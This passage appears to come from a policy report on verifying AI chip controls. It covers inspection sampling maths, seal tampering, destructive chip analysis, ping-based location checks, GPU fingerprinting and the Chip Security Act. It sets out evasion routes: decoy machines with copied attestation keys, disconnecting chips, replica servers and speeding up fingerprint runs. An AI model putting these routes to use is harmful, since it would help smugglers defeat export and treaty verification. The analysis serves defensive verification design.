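A covert attacker could use fewer people and machines by taking longer. Nineteen machines and about 100 people could defeat 10,000 chips in ten years. A group that size would be easier to hide than 1,000 people, but the chips would be obsolete long before the work was done.

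Parshall gives a formula for how long a training run can usefully last before a later one, with better hardware and methods, overtakes it:

*T* = 1/(*g*H + *g*S + *g*I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance for the money, of the efficiency of training methods, and of spending. Under a treaty that slowed all three, they might add up to 0.49, so *T* would be about two years. The computing power would lose almost 40% of its value in each year of delay. At today's rates, hardware improves by 37% a year and methods threefold, so *T* is less than nine months even without counting the growth in spending.

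In the laboratory example, editing the chips takes a year and training on the 8,000 chips that survive takes another. That uses up the two years available under a treaty and is far too slow at today's pace. The attacker could start training on the first chips while the laboratory worked on the rest, or buy more machines to finish sooner, but more machines mean more staff and a larger order to hide. Time pressure may be a better protection than cost against the training of frontier models.

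Smaller violations avoid most of these difficulties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that even a few compromised chips are enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. At the laboratory's prices, defeating 200 chips would cost $11 million plus *F* and occupy four machines and about 20 operators for a year. Even at Grimes's highest rate, the chance that one of those operators would reveal the secret within two years is about 1%.

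## How many altered chips could inspectors miss?

An attacker who has altered thousands of chips and returned them to their servers still has to get them past inspectors. A verifier can't examine every chip in a country's data centres, but it can closely examine a random sample.

Suppose someone has altered a share *f* of the chips, and an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises it with probability *p*. A single random inspection then exposes the attacker with probability *pf* and fails with probability 1 − *pf*. If the inspections are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *pf*)^*n*. The detection probability, the chance of at least one find, is therefore about

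1 − (1 − *pf*)^*n*.

The true chance is slightly higher because inspectors would not pick the same chip twice, but this matters only if they examine a large part of the stock.

If an attacker has altered 10,000 of a million chips and inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, 300 inspections give a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of detecting at least one. If inspectors recognise only one in five, the same 300 inspections give a 45% chance, and they need about 1,500 inspections for 95%. If the attacker altered only 100 chips, inspectors need about 30,000 inspections for 95%, even with perfect recognition.

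| Altered chips in a million | Inspections for 95% if inspectors recognise every altered chip | Inspections for 95% if they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 259,000 | Out of reach |

In the last case, even inspectors who checked all million chips once would miss all ten altered ones 11% of the time. In the other cases, inspectors need to check enough chips to expect about three finds. If the 10,000 altered chips were among ten million instead of one million, that would take about 3,000 inspections, or only 0.03% of the stock.

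### From training runs to smuggled chips

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* brought this idea into AI governance in 2023. In its proposal, each chip saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory at random moments. An inspector visits a randomly chosen chip or has it brought to a neutral site, checks its serial number, reads the fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering. The owner then has to show which training run produced each fingerprint.

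In Shavit's version of the formula, *f* is the smallest share of the owner's chips that could have carried out the run, and *p* is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period. If a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, *p* is 1 − e^−3, or about 95%.

For an owner with 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the old US reporting threshold. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would use about 400 times less computation and take 24,300 inspections to catch. Shavit also considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of 10^25 operations there would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require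 about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a fingerprint saved before a run crosses the threshold proves nothing. They also assume that every chip works at its theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 40%, a run would need two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors could find one of them with about 60% fewer checks.

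Using fewer altered chips for longer barely lowers an owner's chance of being caught. Suppose inspectors check 300 of a million chips each year and recognise every altered chip they check. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 altered H100s lasts 29 days, during which inspectors make about 24 checks and have a 92% chance of finding at least one altered chip. On 10,000 altered H100s, the run lasts nine and a half months, which allows about 238 checks and gives a 91% chance. Inspectors may not find an altered chip until late in the run, since the chance of finding one in the first half is only about 70% in both cases.

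CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied the same method to export controls. If smugglers had diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips, 229 inspections would have a 90% chance of revealing the smuggling. To do this every six months, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, would have to check about one chip in 2,000 each year. Owners would mail the chosen chips to a nearby US government office.

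CNAS estimated a cost of $200 per inspection, plus about $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mostly salaries. Five hundred inspections would cost $10.9 million, and the 30,000 needed to detect tampering if 100 chips in a million were altered would cost only about $17 million. But this budget allows less than ten minutes per chip, with a camera and a device that reads the chip's identity. That may be enough to show that a chip hasn't gone to China, but it is much less likely to reveal that someone has edited a few of its circuits.

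In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) develop the mail-in scheme further, giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. They class the method as novel, meaning export enforcement does not use it yet. They expect little disruption, because data centres already replace broken chips. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. Checking one chip in 2,000 would add about a ninth to that.

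That replacement rate also casts doubt on how well ordinary breakdowns could hide an attack. The industry sources' estimates implied at least 2,000 repairs a year in a cluster of 10,000 chips, but at a rate of 0.45%, only 45 chips would be replaced. Even the 100 chips ruined by the cheap attack would stand out against that number. Repairs are not the same as replacements, and chips in a research centre may be under less strain, but a verifier should find out the normal failure rate before accepting breakdowns as an explanation.

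### Can a verifier afford to miss small violations?

If inspectors check 300 chips at random from a million, an owner who has altered 100 of them has only a 3% chance of being caught. At December's quotes, getting 100 B300s past a location check and into China could bring in up to $30.6 million. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, or about $10 million per chip, to outweigh that gain. For 10,000 altered chips, the gain is a hundred times larger, but the chance of being caught is 95%, so a penalty of about $322,000 per chip would be enough. Sampling therefore strongly deters a large secret project but does little to deter a reseller.

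The same is true of many small violators. If 100 owners each altered 100 chips, 300 inspections would probably catch only about three of the owners, and the other 97 would have little reason to stop. But if the owners were secretly pooling their chips for one large training run, finding one altered chip could expose the whole project. Shavit therefore suggests treating all owners as one large owner when many of them might cooperate.

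Nuclear inspectors accept a similar limitation. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA wants a given chance of finding at least one falsified item if enough material is missing to make up a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies of low-enriched uranium. A significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and each assembly contains 5.2 kilograms, so a thief would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies. Measuring five assemblies at random gives inspectors the 50% chance of finding a dummy that they want for this material. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are much closer to being usable in a bomb, the goal is 90%.

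For rules on training frontier models, 10,000 H100s is a reasonable counterpart to a significant quantity of plutonium, because a smaller group takes too long to finish a large run. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, if at all. About 4,400 B200s have the computing power of 10,000 H100s. If that many chips in a million were altered, inspectors would need about 680 random inspections to detect the tampering, compared with 300 for 10,000 altered H100s. For rules on fine-tuning or running a model, the significant quantity might be 100 chips or fewer, which would make random inspection a weak safeguard.

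### Choosing the chips and giving notice

Inspectors would never select a chip that is missing from their register. They also have to choose chips in a way the owner can't predict, which the Chip Security Act might not ensure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lists "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable method, without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. The wording would still let the Commerce Department choose random inspections.

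A verifier may want to check suspicious owners more often, as CNAS suggests, but this helps an attacker who can pass as trustworthy. Suppose trusted cloud companies hold 800,000 of the million chips and receive only 30 of the 300 inspections. If the 10,000 altered chips all belong to these companies, the detection probability falls from 95% to 31%. CNAS would also exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer, and 1,250 purchases of eight add up to 10,000 chips.

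Advance notice of which chips will be inspected gives the owner time to hide cheating. Two days is probably too short to bring a chip back from a secret site in another country, which is the kind of cheating the mail-in scheme is meant to detect, but it is long enough to remove an attachment such as the interposer in the TEE.fail attack. To detect attacks that the owner can undo, inspectors need to arrive unannounced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and leave security cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The cameras could also record chips being taken to a laboratory.

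The owner might also falsely claim that an altered chip selected for inspection has died. If attackers altered 10,000 of a million chips, about three of them would be among 300 selected. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, one or two of the 300 would have failed during the year anyway, so three dead chips would not be very unusual. A verifier can counter this tactic by requiring owners to report and hand over dead chips before any selection. The chance that at least one of 300 unaltered chips would fail within two days of its selection is less than 1%.

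Finally, inspectors must make sure they are looking at the right object. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, and suggest checking serial numbers first and then using attestation by the running chip to confirm the result. Attestation would expose a non-working replica, but not a device into which an attacker had copied a real chip's attestation key.

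### Forty-three seconds per seal

Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide, especially if the packaging is tamper-evident. The best evidence on tamper-evident devices in general is much less encouraging. For 15 years, a team at Los Alamos tried to open security seals and close them again without being caught by the usual inspection. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team defeated all 244 designs it studied in detail. The median time was 43 seconds for one practised person using simple tools that cost $5. Devising the attack took a median of 12 minutes, though becoming good at it often took much longer.

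Over half of these seals were used for critical applications, and about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to the Los Alamos presentation *cargo security issues 2006* (2006). Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an earlier study of 94 seals by Johnston and Garcia, reached the same conclusions, although its slowest attack took just over two hours.

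The team's claim that it defeated every seal rests partly on its own judgement. It tested only 7% of its 393 attacks in strict blind trials with the seals' real users or inspectors. For 34%, it had no users to test against and relied on experience. In most other cases, the users agreed, after a demonstration or briefing, that the attack would work.

Even so, the figures undermine Petrie and Aarne's argument that nobody could tamper with a large number of sealed devices unnoticed. At 43 seconds each, one person could open and reseal 10,000 enclosures in about 120 hours. At a median of nine cents for each further seal, the materials would cost about $900. But working on the chips inside would take far longer, and a seal designed for AI hardware could be better than those of 2006.

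Improving inspection would help more than buying costlier seals. Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, and most of these countermeasures change how people install and inspect the seals. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks and practise on defeated seals. He also proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which store information when they are installed and erase it when someone tampers with them. An attacker can remove the sign of tampering from an ordinary seal before the inspector comes, but with an anti-evidence seal the attacker would have to restore information that no longer exists. An enclosure that erases the chip's attestation key would work the same way.

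In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, according to its own summary. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how inspectors traditionally cut off a metal seal and brought it to Vienna, where staff examined unique markings inside it. With a newer type, they can compare photographs on the spot. The agency also deploys about 2,000 fibre-optic seals a year, usually alongside metal ones so that an attacker has to defeat both.

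### When every inspector misses the same thing

The calculation with *p* = 0.2 assumes that the inspections are independent. This is reasonable if inspectors miss alterations because they are sometimes tired or a mark is sometimes faint, but not if the attacker's method leaves no trace they know how to find, because then they will miss it on every chip.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the inspectors know the attacker's method and always recognise it, and an 80% chance that they don't know it and never recognise it. The average recognition rate is still 20%, but 1,500 inspections now give a detection probability of 20% instead of 95%. Increasing the number of inspections to a million would not raise that probability.

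Given the attacks already made public, inspectors could realistically miss altered chips. An attacker who copies a key by eavesdropping on a server's memory or measuring a chip's emissions may leave no trace on the chip. Circuit edits are physical changes, so an inspector can find them in principle, but probably not from outside the package.

A verifier unsure how well its method works gains more from examining a few chips with a different method than from examining many more with the same one. Examining 300 chips with a method that detects every alteration is at least as informative as examining 1,500 with a method that detects one in five alterations.

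### Taking chips apart

The most thorough examination destroys the chip. A laboratory removes the layers one by one, photographs each under an electron microscope and compares the images with the original design. Most research on this method concerns hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a circuit during design or manufacture. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls the process expensive, slow and suitable only for a small number of chips. It cites an estimate that good images of the layer connecting the transistors to the wiring cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

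There appears to be no published price for examining a whole AI chip this way, but the time can be roughly estimated. An H100 measures about 800 square millimetres. If the microscope records a point every five nanometres, at 20 million points a second, one layer would take 18 days. Imaging one layer of 300 chips would take 15 microscopes a year. If inspectors photographed only one square millimetre around the licence check, each layer would take about half an hour, but the attacker might then make the change somewhere else.

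The chips themselves are also a large expense, because destructive inspection leaves them unusable, as *Design for Assurance* (2023) notes. Destroying 300 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, and destroying 300 B300s would cost about $21 million. Destroying 30,000 H100s to look for 100 altered ones would cost $900 million. A smaller sample wouldn't be enough, because finding a few unaltered chips doesn't show that the rest are unaltered. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) makes this point about factories that alter only part of a batch, and it also applies to an owner who alters one chip in a hundred.

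Even this examination can miss alterations. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes changes made at the factory that look the same as the original circuit in ordinary electron-microscope images. Special imaging might reveal some of them, but using it across a whole chip would probably be costly and difficult, according to the paper. An owner who edits a finished chip with an ion beam has to cut or add wires, which should be easier to see.

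Ansari considers ordinary data-centre inspections possible now, though labour-intensive. He also cites a scheme for auditing AI developers. The highest of its four levels includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, but its designers think the highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes flag an untampered chip because of a scratch, a badly applied seal or an unrecorded repair. If they flag a share *q* of untampered chips, *n* inspections produce about *nq* false alarms. The table compares the number of false alarms with the number of altered chips found, for samples large enough to give a 95% detection probability in a stock of a million chips.

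| Altered chips and recognition | Inspections | Real finds | False alarms if *q* is 1% | False alarms if *q* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, all recognised | 300 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 10,000, one in five recognised | 1,500 | 3 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100, all recognised | 30,000 | 3 | 300 | 3 |

If the test wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered chips, a search for 100 altered chips would produce about a hundred false accusations for every true one. After so many false accusations, governments would be reluctant to punish anyone over a new one, and a cheater could plausibly claim to have been wrongly flagged too. A country with no altered chips would have a 5% chance of passing 300 inspections without a flag. To give it a 95% chance, the error rate would have to be below about one in 5,800.

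The verifier could act only when at least seven of 300 inspected chips are flagged. It would then accuse an honest country in only about 3% of inspection rounds. But a country with 10,000 altered chips would escape detection about 60% of the time, even if inspectors recognised every altered chip they examined. If the verifier inspected 1,500 chips and set the threshold at 23 flags, the risk to an honest country would be about the same, and the chance of detecting the country with altered chips would be back above 90%.

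The IAEA treats a suspicious measurement as an "alarm" and then investigates the cause, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. A chip inspectorate could do the same by taking apart only the chips that fail a cheaper examination. If that examination wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered chips, the search for 100 altered chips would destroy about 303 H100s instead of 30,000, cutting the cost from about $900 million to $9 million. If the second examination, under a microscope, also wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered chips, for unrelated reasons, false alarms would fall from 300 to three. This approach depends on the cheaper examination catching altered chips, because inspectors wouldn't take apart any chip that passed it.

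## Can a remote check reveal that a chip has been moved or altered?

A server can query every connected chip every day, while inspectors can examine only a sample. If the verifier can trust the responses, inspectors can start with the chips whose responses are late, wrong or missing, rather than picking chips at random.

### What a reply time proves

Ping-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a server's message to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Because the signal has to travel to the chip and back, each millisecond of reply time adds at most 100 kilometres to that maximum distance.

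Suppose a cloud company has promised to keep its chips in Malaysia, in a data centre 50 kilometres from a server in Singapore. The signal takes half a millisecond to make the round trip, plus a little more for network equipment and signing. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds over optical fibre, and even a straight radio link at the full speed of light would take 17. If the verifier accepts only replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds, the company has plenty of room for ordinary delays, but no chip in Shenzhen can pass.

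An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Congestion also only adds time, so the verifier can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply. A slow reply proves very little about where the chip is, but a fast one proves that whatever signed it is nearby.

Satellite positioning is much more precise, to within a few metres in good conditions. But *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that someone can fake the satellite signals with about $200 of equipment, and that genuine signals may not reach inside a data centre. The report estimates that timing methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, a timing difference of under two milliseconds, and delays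 in ordinary internet traffic can easily vary by more than that.

A verifier can estimate a chip's location more precisely by using the speeds that internet traffic actually reaches, which are below the theoretical limit because messages take detours and wait in queues. But an owner with a faster connection can then make the chip seem closer than it is. Suppose traffic in a region usually covers half the theoretical distance, so the verifier takes a reply after 10 milliseconds to mean that the chip is within 500 kilometres. An owner who rents a dark fibre, a cable that carries no other traffic, could put the chip almost 1,000 kilometres away and reply just as quickly. Using the strict limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond avoids this weakness but leaves a larger area in which the chip could be.

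The servers need protection too. An owner who took control of the one in Singapore could make it record any reply time at all.

### Another device with the same key

Suppose the company ships its chips to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Malaysia to receive the pings. If that computer has to forward each random number to the real chip and wait for the signature, the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds and the chip fails the check. But if the computer has a copy of the chip's attestation key, it can sign the number itself and reply as quickly as the chip did before the move. One such computer, with no AI chip of its own, could probably answer for thousands of chips if it had each chip's key.

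*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract these keys. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) However, a smuggler wants the chip to keep working in Shenzhen. That rules out destructive methods such as IOActive's and leaves non-destructive ones, such as measuring the chip's emissions.

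Nobody has published such an attack on an Nvidia AI chip, but at December's prices in China, hiding the removal of a single B300 could be worth up to $306,000, enough to pay for a lot of laboratory work. If the server's main processor signed the answers to the pings instead of the AI chip, an attacker might be able to forge them with the $1,000 equipment from the TEE.fail attack.

### Recognising a chip by its timing

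Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a stored number. No two chips are exactly alike, and the differences affect how quickly signals move through each one. In their scheme, the verifier measures every chip before it is sold and keeps the results. Later, the verifier has the chip repeat a measurement, compares the result with the record and times the reply.

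The measurement makes a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, has more than a hundred of these units working in parallel. In each round, every unit tries to add one to the counter and records the number it finds there, which gives its place in the order. The order differs from chip to chip, so the numbers recorded over many rounds form a fingerprint.

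A single fixed fingerprint would be no better than a key, because the owner could record it and replay it. The verifier therefore sends a new number, called a seed, with each request. The seed determines which of the program's threads in each unit joins the race and how long that thread waits before joining, so every seed gives a different fingerprint. The method is entirely software, so Nvidia wouldn't have to change the chips.

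Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud service and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. They used eight of every ten runs as the chip's record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and 100% of the time when they took the better match of two runs.

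These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs reaches down to 98.5%, and a 1.5% error rate would produce 1,500 wrong results per round in a fleet of 100,000 chips. Distinguishing one chip from 99,999 others could also be harder than distinguishing it from 23. An owner with a very large fleet might find a chip that closely resembles a missing one and use it to pass the checks for both. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more fingerprints per chip.

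Researchers also don't yet know whether a chip's fingerprint changes with age, travel, restarts or temperature. If it drifts, the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest owner could blame drift when a chip no longer matches.

### Keeping the seeds secret

A daily check for five years needs 1,825 seeds, which looks manageable. Recording the answers before sale would occupy each chip for just under 12 hours, at eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed. If a B300 takes a similar time per run, that is about $85 of computing per chip at the American rental price.

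The owner can't work out every possible answer in advance. If the seeds were 32-bit numbers, a chip would take almost 400 years to run them all. But an owner who obtained the verifier's list for one chip could run all 1,825 seeds in an hour and a half, save the answers on an ordinary computer and ship the chip away. Fingerprinting therefore requires protecting a database instead of a secret inside a chip that the owner holds. That is probably better, because the database can stay in a building the attacker doesn't control. But theft of the whole database would be a class break, because the thief could defeat the check for every chip in it.

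Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that someone who has defeated all the known ones would still have to fear that the next request will use a new one. This is a sensible precaution, but the verifier has to develop the programs and run them on each chip before the sale, because it needs a record of how the chip behaved before the owner had it.

### The distance hidden in 29 milliseconds

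The biggest difficulty is how long the program takes, because the verifier measures travel time and computing time together. An owner who computes the answer 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel another 2,900 kilometres and back. That is further than Shenzhen is from Singapore. The decoy in Malaysia could then forward the seed to the real chip and still return the correct fingerprint on time.

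| Time saved by the owner | Hidden distance if a run takes 2.9 seconds | Hidden distance if a run takes 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 290 km | 10 km |
| 1% | 2,900 km | 100 km |
| 5% | 14,500 km | 500 km |

Tee and Happel warn that owners might improve the program or run the chip above its normal speed, and a 1% gain does not seem hard to achieve. Natural variation in computing time causes the same problem. To locate a chip to within 100 kilometres, the verifier must know the computing time to within a millisecond, or about 0.03% of a run. The paper does not report how much the run time varied.

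A shorter program would help, because a 1% speedup on a program that took a tenth of a second would hide only 100 kilometres. But it would also have fewer rounds, giving the verifier less to compare, so accuracy would presumably fall. The verifier couldn't solve the problem by using a quick signed ping to check distance and the slow fingerprint to check identity, because a decoy with a copied key could answer the ping while the real chip computed the fingerprint in Shenzhen.

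The scheme would also fail if someone could simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. Tee and Happel acknowledge that ruling this out would take several rounds of testers attacking the method and its designers improving it, and that knowing how Nvidia's chips work internally would help greatly. Nvidia keeps those details secret, so they developed the program by trial and error. Happel works for TamperSec, which makes protective enclosures for AI hardware, so at least one of the two has a commercial interest in the conclusion that keys stored on chips are unsafe.

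At its present speed, fingerprinting can help show that a particular chip still exists and is connected, but it can't yet show where the chip is.

### Altered chips that give the right answers

A remote check detects an alteration only if the alteration changes the chip's response. Replacing the firmware should change it, because modified firmware will fail Nvidia's attestation unless the attacker has also copied the key or corrupted the measurement.

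Someone who edits the circuits to cut the connection between the licence check and the rest of the chip leaves the firmware and the attestation key unchanged, so the chip still passes attestation and answers pings as before. It is unclear whether the chip's fingerprint would change, because Tee and Happel didn't test altered chips, but a small cut in a circuit that takes no part in the race would probably have no effect. If the fingerprint did change, the verifier could not tell without further research whether an ion beam or a new cooling system had caused it.

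Tamper-responsive hardware can make an alteration detectable by a remote check by erasing the chip's attestation key. The chip can then no longer sign, so it fails the next ping wherever it is. To the verifier, this looks the same as a chip that has broken down or lost its connection.

### Why pings beat inspections on cost

The most thorough comparison of methods comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher there, explained the results in an interview with Tavenner in October 2026. He and two colleagues reviewed five types of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, tools for managing inventories, and geolocation, which includes pings. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also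 failed on accuracy or verifiability.

This verdict weakens the case for the mail-in scheme that CNAS proposed and Avellar and Grunewald developed further. CSET's caution seems justified, because smugglers allegedly had convincing replicas of whole servers ready for inspectors. But a mail-in inspection that tests the working chip would be harder to cheat than one that relies on labels.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

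Rough arithmetic suggests that pings would be a cheaper way to find diverted chips than physical inspections. IAPS estimates that a software-based ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In the CNAS scheme, 500 mail-in inspections cost $10.9 million. If 1% of exported chips have been diverted, those inspections should find about five, at more than $2 million each. At the same rate, a million exported chips would include 10,000 diverted ones, and pings would be the better bargain if they exposed just one. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the CNAS figure covers a single year and the IAPS figure leaves out the cost of investigating suspicious results. But the gap is so wide that even quite large errors would not change which method is cheaper per diverted chip found.

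The advantage CSET found for pings depends on many smugglers lacking the skill or money to copy keys. If every smuggler left a decoy with a copied key, pings would detect nothing, however much was spent on them, while an inspector who asked to see the chips would still find some of them missing. The assumption fits the present fairly well, since most traders in China's black market know little about the hardware. It would fit poorly if the smuggler were a state, or if someone sold key-copying as a service.

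This comparison also depends heavily on how it treats chips that don't answer. A smuggler has no reason to let a chip in Shenzhen report its location truthfully, and can most easily prevent that by disconnecting the chip. If silence counts as detection, pings find almost every diverted chip that has no decoy; otherwise, they find only those whose new owners carelessly left the reporting switched on.

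Feldgoise said that pings have serious limitations, and he recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### What silence means

A verifier that gets no reply from a chip cannot tell whether the chip has broken down, has been disconnected by its owner, or is in another country. The chips that IAPS considers suspicious include those that have never reported, have stopped reporting, or report an impossible location, such as the middle of the Pacific Ocean. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time is another warning sign, although this can also happen when a data centre changes its internet connection.

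A chip's failure to respond is a more useful lead when few legitimate chips are also unresponsive. Suppose a million chips are subject to the check, smugglers have diverted some of them, and all the diverted chips stop responding. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald reported for a supercomputing centre, about 4,500 legitimate chips would also fail in a year. If owners promptly reconnected all their other chips, inspectors could choose from a short list of unresponsive chips instead of the whole million. The table assumes that inspectors who ask for a diverted chip always discover that it is missing.

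| Diverted chips in a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of a find | Checks among silent chips, if 4,500 honest ones are silent | Checks among silent chips, if 200,000 honest ones are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 | 600 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 137 | 6,000 |

Visiting silent chips works much better than random inspection when the violation is small. Random inspection is nearly useless against a reseller who has diverted 100 chips, but 137 visits to silent chips would probably be enough to find one of them. The last column shows how easily this advantage shrinks if every chip sent for repair stays on the list. It assumes one repair per chip every five years, the lower of the rates that industry sources gave for Nvidia's chips. To keep the list short, the verifier needs honest owners to report repairs, reconnect working chips within days and hand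 over dead ones.

A smuggler could try to keep losses within the normal failure rate. With 1,000 chips and a failure rate of 0.45%, that would allow only four or five missing chips a year, too few to make much money. Someone who removed all 1,000 in a year would stand out immediately, but by then the chips would be gone, and a shell company might be gone too. Detection is therefore useful mainly for finding the people who sold or shipped the chips before they do it again.

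Location checks are useful only if people follow up on the leads they produce. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely constrained. Supporters of location checks see this shortage as a reason to use them. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the checks would let the bureau direct its few investigators to suspicious cases. That is right as long as someone acts on those cases. If smugglers learn that nothing happens to the owners of chips that stop responding, disconnecting a chip will defeat the whole system without any attack on the hardware.

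A regime could also impose a direct penalty when a chip stops responding. IAPS discusses region locking, which disables or slows a chip if the verifier can't confirm its location. A smuggler would then gain nothing by disconnecting the chip and would have to copy its key or break the lock. This would make the physical attacks described earlier much more attractive than they are today, when pulling out a cable is enough.

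### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, may soon become the first American law to require such checks. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

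A House committee passed a revised version, which Rehman quotes, in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on every covered chip that is exported. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The department would choose among several kinds of mechanism. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company statements, and pings, which would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. It calls pings the toughest option. The level of protection varies widely, since a smuggler can simply lie in a written statement but needs a copied key to fake a ping. The committee's version limits the mechanisms to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. On a strict reading, that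 would exclude fingerprinting from the first set of rules, even if researchers solved its problems a few months later.

In early December the Chip Security Act became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the House bill includes it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote within days. One of the other two chip bills in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class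 chips to China for at least 18 months. That would keep the B300 contraband there and help maintain the premium that smugglers earn.

The chip industry opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

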